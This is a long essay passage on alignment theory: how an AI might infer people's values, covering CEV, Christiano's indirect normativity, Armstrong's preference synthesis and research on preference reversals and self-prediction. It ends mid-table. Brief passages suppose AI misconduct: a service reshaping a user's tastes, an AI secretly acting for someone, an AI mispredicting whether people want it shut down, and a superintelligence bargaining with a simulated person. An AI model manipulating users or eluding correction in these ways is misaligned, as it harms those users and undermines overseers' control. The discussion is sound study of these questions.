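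Michael Smith named the two approaches in *Internal Reasons* (1995). On the *example model*, people should do what their ideal selves would do. On the *advice model*, they should do what their ideal selves would want them to do, given what they are actually like. Smith imagines losing a humiliating game of squash and being so angry that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. A fully rational Smith would calmly walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the angry Smith walks over, he will probably hit the man. The rational Smith, knowing this, would want the angry Smith to smile politely and leave.

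The same problem comes up with X's money. An ideal X with perfect self-control might carry a high-limit credit card because it is convenient and they would never misuse it. That doesn't justify giving the card to the actual X, who spends when upset. An AI that imitated the ideal X would apply for the card, but one that followed the ideal X's advice would probably set a low limit.

The advice model has its own problem because it depends on the adviser wishing the actual person well. The philosopher David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that someone with complete knowledge might see a return to ordinary life much as we would see severe brain damage, and might prefer that their ordinary self die. Requiring the adviser to want what is good for the actual person would make the account circular, because we were supposed to use the adviser's wishes to determine what is good for that person.

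### Professor Procrastinate

The advice model also leaves open how far the adviser should plan around a person's likely misconduct. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) has become the usual starting point. In its example, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. He could accept and write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, and having no review is the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. Its own version is about commenting on a graduate student's paper, with a job offer at stake.

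The argument needs only a ranking of the outcomes, but some illustrative numbers will be useful later.

| What Procrastinate does | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines, so that someone less suitable writes it | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write it | 0 |

*Actualists* and *possibilists* agree that Procrastinate could write the review but wouldn't if he accepted. Actualists compare what would actually happen after each choice. If he accepted, the result would be worth 0, and if he declined, it would be worth 5, so they conclude that he ought to decline. Possibilists look for the best course of action he could follow over the rest of his life. That course begins with accepting, so they conclude that he ought to accept.

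Possibilists object that, under actualism, Procrastinate's own laziness releases him from a duty that a more diligent colleague would have. Actualists can reply that if he accepts, as possibilists advise, but never writes the review, the book goes unreviewed.

Actualism has an odd consequence, which Jackson and Pargetter acknowledge. Procrastinate ought to say no, but he also ought to say yes and then write, because that would be best. He can't do both. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did say yes and then write, it would be false that he wouldn't write after saying yes, so the reason for saying no would disappear. They also distinguish judging options from deciding which options to compare. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say the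 right set of options depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to". To answer "Should he accept?", we compare accepting with declining, while to answer "Should he accept and write?", we compare whole courses of action.

If Procrastinate's ideal self never misses a deadline, then on the example model he should accept, because that self would accept and write the review. The advice model favours declining only if the adviser treats his failure to write as settled. An adviser who tells him, "You can write it, so accept and then write it," is also advising the actual Procrastinate. Similarly, in the squash example, Smith's calm self could have advised the angry one to walk over, shake hands and not hit anyone. Smith gets the more sensible answer by assuming that the adviser plans around his temper, but the advice model alone doesn't justify that assumption.

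Suppose an AI answers Procrastinate's invitations for him. Possibilists don't ask anyone to ignore what *other* people will do. They only deny that a person's own future failings can excuse that person. From the AI's point of view, Procrastinate is another person, so both sides can agree that the AI should take his likely failure into account. If $p$ is the probability that he writes the review after accepting, accepting is better when

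$$10p + 0(1-p) > 5$$

or in other words when $p$ is more than one half. At $p = 0.2$, accepting has an expected value of only 2. If the AI could raise $p$ to 0.7 by arranging for him to send a draft to a colleague each Friday, accepting would be worth 7 and would beat declining.

The reason he would fail also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that people can fail to follow through because of ignorance or lack of skill as well as bad character. If Procrastinate would miss the deadline only because he has the wrong date, the AI should tell him the date. If the AI declines every invitation, he will never get a chance to show that he has become more reliable, so a mistaken forecast could go uncorrected for years.

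The same dispute arises when Procrastinate asks the AI what he should do. A good answer would probably be that he should accept and write the review, but that he should decline if he isn't going to write it. An AI that gave only the second half of this answer would be treating his failure to write the review as outside his control.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Philosophers developed these accounts to explain what is good for people or what people have reason to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal of this kind for a superintelligent machine. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) later recommended that work on machine ethics consider the philosophers' accounts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The person helping him knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would respect Fred's decision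 without helping him. Because Fred wants the diamond, there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*.

Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. Yudkowsky mentions several options, such as advising Fred to ask for box B, handing him box B, secretly moving the diamond to box A, or letting him learn from the mistake. These all respond to the same volition, but they differ greatly in how much of the decision they leave to Fred.

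Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible futures would lead him to different answers. But his current wishes are still relevant, since he wouldn't want a machine to destroy everything he cares about, even if he can't imagine the machine. The AI would need a procedure for getting from the actual Fred to the Fred who could answer. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the *dynamic* and admits that for now the term stands for "something complicated".

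The proposal is that the AI carry out the volition of humanity as a whole, and four conditions describe the people whose wishes count.

- They *know more*, like a Fred who knows where the diamond is.
- They *think faster*, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with ropes and sticks might find a much simpler one after another week's thought.
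- They are *more the people they wished they were*. Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that the real motive is hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Fred's volition therefore doesn't include killing Steve.
- They have *grown up farther together*. People change their minds through contact with other people, so the AI should extrapolate a society and not a collection of isolated individuals.

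The AI should act where the wishes of these improved people agree and keep options open where they don't. People's wishes also determine how the method works. For example, if Fred would not want his jealousy to influence the result, the AI should leave it out. The method can even replace itself if people would prefer a different one.

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At short distance you would agree as soon as someone explained it, at medium distance you would need a long education first, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

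All three should make the AI more cautious, and much more so about causing things than preventing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. He also rejects majority voting, because a strong, consistent wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

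Yudkowsky's main argument for this indirect approach is that giving an AI a list of moral principles would leave too much out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and programmers who wrote down ten principles would omit most of them. They might get a machine that keeps people safe but takes away their liberty. They would also preserve the moral errors of their own time, as a list written when slavery was accepted would have done. CEV is meant to let moral growth continue and to avoid giving a few programmers the power to choose humanity's future.

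Yudkowsky argues that CEV has a safeguard, because the AI should replace itself or shut down if our extrapolated selves would not want it to act on their wishes. But the AI would discover their objection through the same extrapolation it uses for everything else. An AI that seriously mispredicts what people would want may also mispredict whether they would want it to stop. As Yudkowsky recognises, the programmers therefore need a fairly good dynamic from the beginning, though not a perfect one.

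Yudkowsky was unsure of the details from the start. Within days of drafting the essay, he decided that some of its rules about coherence belonged in a description of a nice place to live rather than in the initial dynamic, whose job is to work out what people want. He added that in 2005 he might abandon CEV altogether. A LessWrong page also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his later clarification that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, and is not a prediction that they will agree. By 2022, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he had concluded that CEV was far too complicated a goal for anyone's first attempt at a highly capable AI. He was judging what developers can build, and did not withdraw his view of what an ideal AI would aim at.

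### Christiano's indirect normativity

Yudkowsky left the dynamic as a placeholder. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, tried to replace it with something exactly defined in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He took the term "indirect normativity" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for giving an AI a way to determine its goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Christiano's proposal has four steps.

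1. Define a mathematical model of one person's brain, which determines how that person would respond to any input.
2. Define a simulated environment in which the person is safe and has vast computing power and as much time as they need.
3. Consider what would happen if the person reflected there for what might be centuries, with whatever tools and simulated company they chose to create, and finally wrote down a utility function.
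4. Give the AI the goal of maximising that utility function, whatever it turns out to be.

The model and the environment together determine an answer even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the millionth digit of pi. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, an essay on a personal blog, makes a similar comparison with the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. We can still estimate it, because the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every $9 \times 10^{29}$ of the numbers below that limit is prime. In the same way, an AI that could never calculate the utility function might still be confident that the function ranks a flourishing world above a dead one.

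Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the general idea in symbols. The utility $U(w)$ of a possible world $w$ is how good I would judge $w$ to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI then chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(w) \mid do(a)\,]$$

which is the expected utility of doing $a$. This formula has the AI plan around predicted failure. Suppose that Procrastinate reflects for centuries and still gives the three outcomes values of 10, 5 and 0. The AI will forecast what the present Procrastinate would do after accepting, and if $p$ is 0.2 it will decline for him. His reflection fixes the values, and his actual habits fix the probabilities. The AI would go easier on his habits only if he also valued having the chance to overcome them.

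Christiano's definition is exact, but someone has to choose what goes into it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the simulated person should be able to feel hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out. But people may need to know what suffering is like to care about those who suffer. The programmers must also choose whose brain to model, at what age, and how long to let the person think. Each of these seemingly technical choices could change the final utility function. Readers also worried early on that the simulated person might guess what their answer is for, and that a powerful AI might find a way to bargain with them for an easily achieved goal.

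Christiano never recommended building this AI. He called the proposal an inadequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but also the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which he wrote with two colleagues, sketches a version that relies less on imaginary people. The AI keeps real people safe, and they choose somewhat wiser successors or future selves to defer to, who choose others in turn, so each person has to judge only the next step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealisation would lead everyone to the same answer. In a reply to him, Christiano said that what an idealised self would judge good is a useful guide to what is good, but doesn't work as a definition of it. He now appears to claim less for the idealised self than the 2012 proposal might suggest, while still thinking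 that people should often defer to it.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong thinks a long period of reflection is the wrong place to look for a person's values. In 2018 he compared four ways of finding out what people want: watching what they choose, asking them, noting emotions such as regret and joy, and following an explicit procedure such as CEV or Christiano's. In familiar situations these methods mostly agree. For example, someone who regrets a bad meal will say it was bad and avoid the restaurant.

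Armstrong compares this to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. A thermometer, a barometer and a glance at the clouds all give the same forecast there, so the townspeople could come to think that all three measure one thing. When the first warm rainstorm arrives, the three give different forecasts, and it makes no sense to ask which of them was measuring "the weather" all along. A powerful AI could create situations as new to us as rain would be to the town, including some we would want, such as a world without poverty. What people choose, say and regret might then diverge, and none of these methods would show us which one to trust.

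The methods also fail in ordinary life. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games in 1919, so anyone who assumed they wanted to win would have been wrong. People lie in court, and they pay to feel afraid at horror films. We usually notice such exceptions, and programmers could add a correction for each one they think of. But Armstrong argues that a list of corrections gives an AI no guidance about the cases nobody thought of, and that the AI needs a theory that explains why each correction is right. People's choices alone can't supply that theory, because Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes.

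Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, objected that Armstrong was unfair to Christiano's proposal. If the simulated people spend their time trying to work out what human values are, their answer should have some connection to human values. Armstrong replied that the process could go wrong in ways we can already describe, such as social pressure or people becoming strange in a strange environment. If we can describe how the process would get our values wrong, its output can't be what we mean by our values. This seems right, although it still lets us use such a process as evidence about our values, which is close to Christiano's later view.

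In 2019 Armstrong set out how an AI might build a utility function from a person's present attitudes. It would start from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons a person makes in their own mental model of the world, changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor" or "it would be worse if people saw me". Armstrong proposes treating these comparisons as preferences. He doesn't claim to have discovered that they are what preferences really are, and he thinks any method has to make some assumption of this kind.

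People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI fills in the rest by working out how the person would respond to short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short, because a long scenario could create a preference that the person didn't have before. The AI estimates how strongly the person holds each preference and gives less weight to those about extreme situations, where people hardly know what they are imagining. It then extends each preference to cases the person hasn't considered, and adds them up. A simple version is

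$$U(s) = \sum_i k_i\,u_i(s)$$

where $u_i(s)$ is how well a situation $s$ satisfies preference $i$, and $k_i$ is that preference's weight.

Suppose X has been invited to an expensive dinner. X wants to be seen paying their share rather than be thought stingy, with a weight of 6, and wants to have a month's rent in the bank, with a weight of 4. X can afford only one of these, so X goes to dinner. But X also has a meta-preference to care less about what friends think. Armstrong uses meta-preferences to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. If this one halves the weight of 6, X stays at home, because 4 is more than 3. If it only reduces the weight to 5.4, X still goes to dinner. A meta-preference can therefore change the result without automatically overruling the preference it is about, which partly answers Watson's objection that higher-order desires have no special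 authority.

Armstrong expects most conflicts to have a compromise. If X could invite the friends home for a cheap meal and satisfy each preference four fifths as well, that option would score $0.8 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 4 = 8$ and beat both of the others. Armstrong treats preferences about what sort of person to be separately, because they are easy to lose in a sum. Professor Procrastinate may want to be someone who keeps his promises and also want the review to exist. An AI that secretly wrote the review for him would satisfy only the second wish.

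People also have preferences about how an AI should combine their preferences. For example, a philosopher might want a simple set of values and give more weight to general principles than to particular attachments. The AI works down from the most general of these preferences, using each level to adjust how it combines the preferences at the level below. Preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to reject any values that a machine attributes to you, can break this process, and Armstrong leaves them as an open problem.

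The resulting utility function is much less idealised than what Yudkowsky or Christiano proposed. Armstrong says that it corrects factual mistakes but not bad character, so a cruel person's utility function will be cruel unless that person wishes to be kinder. The AI can calculate it without the person becoming any wiser. Armstrong chose a utility function as the end product mainly because an AI can modify itself without such a goal drifting. He thinks the inconsistent preferences people start with are less stable. That stability is a drawback for anyone who wants their values to keep developing, and he admits that his method handles moral growth poorly.

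The most serious doubts concern the steps that Armstrong leaves to machine learning. Wei Dai pointed out that many people value conscious experience, but nobody knows how to tell which physical systems are conscious, so extending that preference to every possible world would require solving a hard philosophical problem. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, but he placed the difficulty in an earlier step, where the AI works out what people's concepts refer to. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, which is sympathetic to the project, objects that it relies too much on parts designed by hand, when large models trained on a lot of data have often done better. It also warns that people often say things about how to combine their values that "would be disastrous if implemented". People may therefore have thought least about the general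 preferences that govern the whole calculation.

In 2019 Armstrong gave his route at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95% chance of containing some ideas that would help other approaches. He has since concentrated on the step that Wei Dai questioned. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he discusses how an AI could extend a concept sensibly when circumstances change, such as when a system that recognises hot dogs is shown a new combination of sausage and bread. The same problem arises with preferences. If X has always wanted "natural" food and a laboratory starts growing meat that is healthier and pollutes less, the AI has to work out whether X cared about health and pollution or about where the meat came from.

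## Giving up preferences as the target

The proposals so far disagree about which of a person's preferences an AI should look for, but they all assume that the preference exists and that the AI should aim at it. Some psychologists and economists dispute the first assumption, arguing that people often have no settled preference until someone asks. Some AI researchers accept that people have preferences but want AI to aim at something else, such as the values behind them or the standards of a particular job.

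### Preferring one bet and pricing the other higher

Someone who prefers one thing to another should also put a higher price on the thing they prefer. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found that people often put a higher price on the bet they didn't choose.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | +$3.95 |
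| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | +$3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these students, 127 asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it, whereas random mistakes would have produced reversals in both directions. Students reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't, so they weren't torn between the bets.

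Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down for the odds, usually not far enough, so a $16 prize raises the price. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, differences in the prizes affected people's prices but not their choices, while differences in the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. An AI that learned X's taste for risk from X's prices would buy X long shots, and one that learned it from X's choices would buy safe bets. An AI couldn't simply trust the choices, because the size of the prize hardly affected them.

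The obvious reply is that reversals are errors, which people would correct if someone pointed them out. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with 14 men who received careful instructions and played for real money. Eleven reversed at least once, and the experimenter then pressed each of them to change his answers. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three did so only after a demonstration of a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose the person money. Two refused. This gives the reply some support, but the experimenter pushed harder the longer a man held out, so some of the nine who changed their answers may just have given in.

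An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how hard the correction can be. The student preferred a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points to one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, but he priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein proposed to sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 401. He would be 149 points poorer and hold neither bet, and she could do it again. He saw the problem immediately and said he might change something. But he said that cutting his price for the long shot to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational", and that he wouldn't be happier playing the long shot.

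The student knew that his answers were inconsistent, but he couldn't find a revision he believed in. If he eventually settled on one, he might be deciding what the bet was worth to him rather than discovering it. Joe Carlsmith thinks people must decide some of their values in this way. But the two bets were unfamiliar and almost equally good on average, and nobody has trouble ranking a gain of $4 above a loss of $4. Reversals suggest that people make up some preferences on the spot when the options are close, which is a much weaker claim than that people have no preferences. The effect also extends beyond students with imaginary tickets. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work in Las Vegas and found reversals even for bets that lose money on average.

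### The inner rational agent

Many economists responded to findings like these by treating the inconsistencies as mistakes and trying to reconstruct something like Harsanyi's true preferences from the data. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how a doctor might do this when choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about medical risks, but the answers conflict. The doctor would estimate how much the patient overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, correct the answers for both, and pick the treatment that the corrected preferences favour. An AI could easily do the same with X's data.

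Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser inside a shell of human psychology. Economists attribute every inconsistency to the shell, but they don't explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Having owned a mug for a minute seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

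Infante and colleagues also doubt that better reasoning would remove the inconsistency. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudging" people towards better choices, count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, whose choice of food in a cafeteria depends on what is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory stocked with every published fact. The position of the cream cake may still affect SuperReasoner's choice. He knows everything about the cake, but seeing it first may make him fancy it, and that isn't an error of reasoning.

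Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two energy suppliers sell the same product and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can assume that the customer wanted to pay less. The prices rank the two options whatever the customer's state of mind, but there is no similar ranking of apples and cream cakes. X's savings account with the hidden fees is like the energy case, so an AI can correct X's choice without any theory of X's inner self.

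Defenders of purification have a good answer to the complaint about psychology. *The Econ within or the Econ above* separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference belongs to a coherent set that an observer works out for the person, so nobody has to believe that a little economist inside the person already holds it. This doesn't settle the price of the mug, because a person who values it at $3.12 in both situations is coherent, and so is one who values it at $7.12 in both.

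Infante and colleagues also criticise the philosopher Daniel Hausman, though they acknowledge in their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman denies that satisfying someone's preferences is what makes their life go well. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what does, so long as the person is well informed and free of problems such as addiction or inattention. Such evidence can be useful even when it is inexact, since whichever price for the mug is right, both are evidence that X would like to have it and would give it up for $50.

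### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that preferences can stand in for people's values but should not be the target of AI alignment. They call the view they reject "preferentist" and divide it into four theses.

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
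2. Being rational means maximising expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

Few people explicitly defend all four, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment assume at least two. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* offers some support. Most of the 94 papers on value alignment it reviews don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The review probably overstates how common this is across the field, though, because it found its papers by following citations to four well-known works on RLHF and related methods.

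Their main argument against the first thesis is that a preference records only that X ranks one option above another, not X's reasons. So an AI can't use X's long history of choosing "natural" food to predict what X would think of laboratory meat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. X evaluates the options using separate concepts, such as health and naturalness, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and then decides. An AI that modelled all three stages would expect X to rate laboratory meat well on health and badly on naturalness, and would recognise that it still had to learn how X weighs the two.

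Sometimes people can't weigh their options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option without being indifferent, because an extra £1,000 on one side wouldn't settle the choice. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

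Defenders of the second thesis argue that someone with such gaps is vulnerable to a money pump. X could swap staying for moving, then swap moving for staying with £1,000 less. Neither swap goes against X's preferences, but X ends up £1,000 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, that X can keep the gap and avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one X has already turned down. This doesn't help Lichtenstein's student, whose answers had no gap but formed a cycle.

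On the third thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that an AI can sometimes aim at what X would want if better informed, when X's preferences change because X is learning. But X might also adopt a new way of life, come to enjoy an art by practising it, or get used to deprivation. X's later preferences are different but not better informed, and more information won't settle whether the AI should serve the earlier X or the later one.

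They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role. For a narrow job, such as planning a trip, it can still maximise a score, because people are usually willing to trade comfort against time. A general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, putting the user's values ahead of passing requests where necessary, letting those values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to harm other people. Suppose X asks it whether to emigrate. A system built to satisfy X's preferences would estimate which country X ranks higher and steer X there. A good assistant would help X learn what life would be like in each country and leave the choice to X, without pretending that one is better.

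Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against the fourth thesis. They think the people affected should negotiate these standards, and that adding up preferences can give the wrong answer. In their example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted short stories. Adding up those answers would favour building it, but copyright holders might deserve a veto.

A defender of preferences can point out that much of this still depends on them. One justification that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer for the veto is that everyone would prefer it on reflection, which makes idealised preference the test of a good norm. They also expect developers to teach an AI the standards by training it on people's judgements of good assistance, and they concede that the AI must still learn what each user prefers. To put X's values ahead of X's requests, the assistant has to know that X's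 order for a takeaway goes against something X values, and it can't work that out from the duties of an assistant alone.

The defender is right about this, but the standards also limit what an AI may do with a preference once it has found it, something a more accurate reading of X would not do. An assistant might know exactly which country X would pick after years of reflection and still be wrong to pressure X to move there.

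### Recording values instead of rankings

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a sequel of sorts with two of the same researchers, extends the complaint to institutions. It argues that companies, markets and governments, and the AI systems they use, should serve what people value. At present, the paper says, what gets measured has less to do with what a user cares about at each step. A wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue for the market.

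They argue that correcting preferences for bias or ignorance requires judgements from outside those preferences. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information, or which circumstances make a choice unreliable, and a ranking of options can't settle either question. Writing values down in ordinary language doesn't solve the problem. An AI instructed to be helpful still has to work out whether helping a student with a take-home exam means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

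Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value". These models restrict what counts as a value and record how values relate to each other, but leave people to supply the values. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without telling them what to say. Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and others for deciding how a chatbot should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

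If developers asked people how a chatbot should answer a woman considering an abortion, some would want it to advise her to keep the baby and others would want the reverse. If developers asked for principles, they might get slogans. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when choosing a good answer. Some who at first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion came to focus on whether she could talk to mentors she trusted, and on how her decision related to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in this situation, and an algorithm used their judgements to find which values ranked as wisest. A chatbot trained on the original preferences would tell her what to do, while one guided by the mentoring value might help her think of an older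 person to talk to.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for a question about abortion, but it measures approval of the procedure. The method doesn't include the further step of using the winning values to produce the chatbot's answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

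The method also learns from what people say, in an interview with a language model that may influence their answers. Someone might sincerely believe that scripture settles the question and feel that the interviewer has replaced their conviction with a milder one. Edelman and colleagues would answer that the method is meant to find what lies behind slogans. But deciding that a view is only a slogan is a substantial judgement about the person who holds it, so the grammar is less neutral than the comparison suggests. A better defence is that every method of learning values needs some such judgement, and theirs at least lets people inspect it.

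### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* objects that *Full-Stack Alignment* describes what good systems would look like without saying how to train or control them. *Constructive Alignment* bases its own proposal on the claim that people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values, and that these change partly through using the AI. The AI therefore helps produce the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

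Under this proposal, the AI still tries to improve a person's well-being, but within limits. It should avoid setting the person's layers of preference against each other or making their factual beliefs less accurate, and it should leave them able to endorse the result afterwards. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. It should also limit how much it changes what they want, and this limit most clearly shows how such a system would behave differently.

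Take a video service that recommends whatever X will enjoy most tonight. It may show X more and more short, fast clips, until X no longer has the patience for anything longer. To measure this kind of influence, *Constructive Alignment* compares X's expected preferences under the service's policy $\pi$ with X's expected preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention. If $\theta_t$ stands for X's preferences at time $t$ and $d$ is a measure of distance, the gap is

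$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The policy is acceptable only if the gap never exceeds a maximum $\delta_{\max}$ and the gaps over the whole period add up to no more than a budget $B$.

Suppose we measure X's preferences by the share of viewing time X would like to spend on short clips, and that this share would stay at 20% under the baseline. The maximum gap is 15 percentage points, and the budget is 30 points over three months. A service that raised the share to 30%, 40% and then 50% would produce gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points, breaking both limits. A service that mixed in longer films and raised the share to 25%, 28% and then 30% would produce gaps of 5, 8 and 10 points. It would stay within both limits, even if X enjoyed some evenings a little less.

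The limits apply to change in either direction. If X wishes to give up short clips altogether, a service that cut their share to zero in the first month would have a gap of 20 points and break the rule by doing what X wished. *Constructive Alignment* recognises a version of this problem, saying that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where a person's existing preferences involve harm such as addiction, and that in education a human tutor might be a better comparison. So someone has to choose the baseline, and that choice raises much the same questions as choosing an idealisation procedure.

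Micah Carroll and colleagues had proposed a rule that avoids the choice. The AI would act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Few actions would pass this test, so the AI would often do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that developers can't avoid deciding which changes in a person count as improvements, and that they should make those decisions openly.

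A defender of preferences can accept most of this. The well-being that the AI tries to improve includes satisfying the person's preferences, and the AI has to estimate that well-being from the person's behaviour, feedback and language. Even to check the limits, the video service would have to know what X wants now and predict what X would have come to want without the service. If it asks X, the answer will be only as accurate as X's self-knowledge.

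## How well people know what they would do and what they would want

If the video service asks X what X would watch without its recommendations, X has to imagine a situation that hasn't happened. Every method that asks people questions relies on answers like this. The answers can be informative because they are right on average, so that people who say they would exercise twice a week do, on average, exercise twice a week. They can also be informative if everyone is too optimistic but the answers still rank people correctly, so that those who say four times exercise more than those who say two. An AI that knew how much people tend to overstate could correct for it and use the ranking.

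### Flowers, interviews and shocks

Psychologists have often tested such answers by asking people whether they would do the right thing and then watching what they, or people like them, did. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked Cornell students about an upcoming charity sale of daffodils. 83% expected to buy at least one flower, and on average they thought 56% of their fellow students would. When the sale came, 43% did. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. Students who actually had the $5 gave $1.53.

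The students had a fairly good idea of how generous students are, but they expected to be more generous themselves. The Psychologist (2014), the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that people also think they are more likely than others to vote or to cooperate with a partner in an experiment. An AI forecasting what someone will give may therefore do better to ask that person what similar people give. But neither experiment shows that the students acted against their wishes. Someone who expected to buy a daffodil and didn't may have regretted it, or may have decided there were better ways to help.

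Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, studied a more stressful situation. They asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether it was important for women to wear bras to work. They told the women to write how they thought they would react, not how they thought they should. The researchers then advertised a research job, and 50 other women came for what they thought were real interviews. Interviewers asked 25 of them the same three questions and asked the other 25 questions that were just as surprising but not sexual, such as whether people found them morbid.

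| Response to the sexual questions | Imagined (197 women) | Real (25 women) |
|---|---|---|
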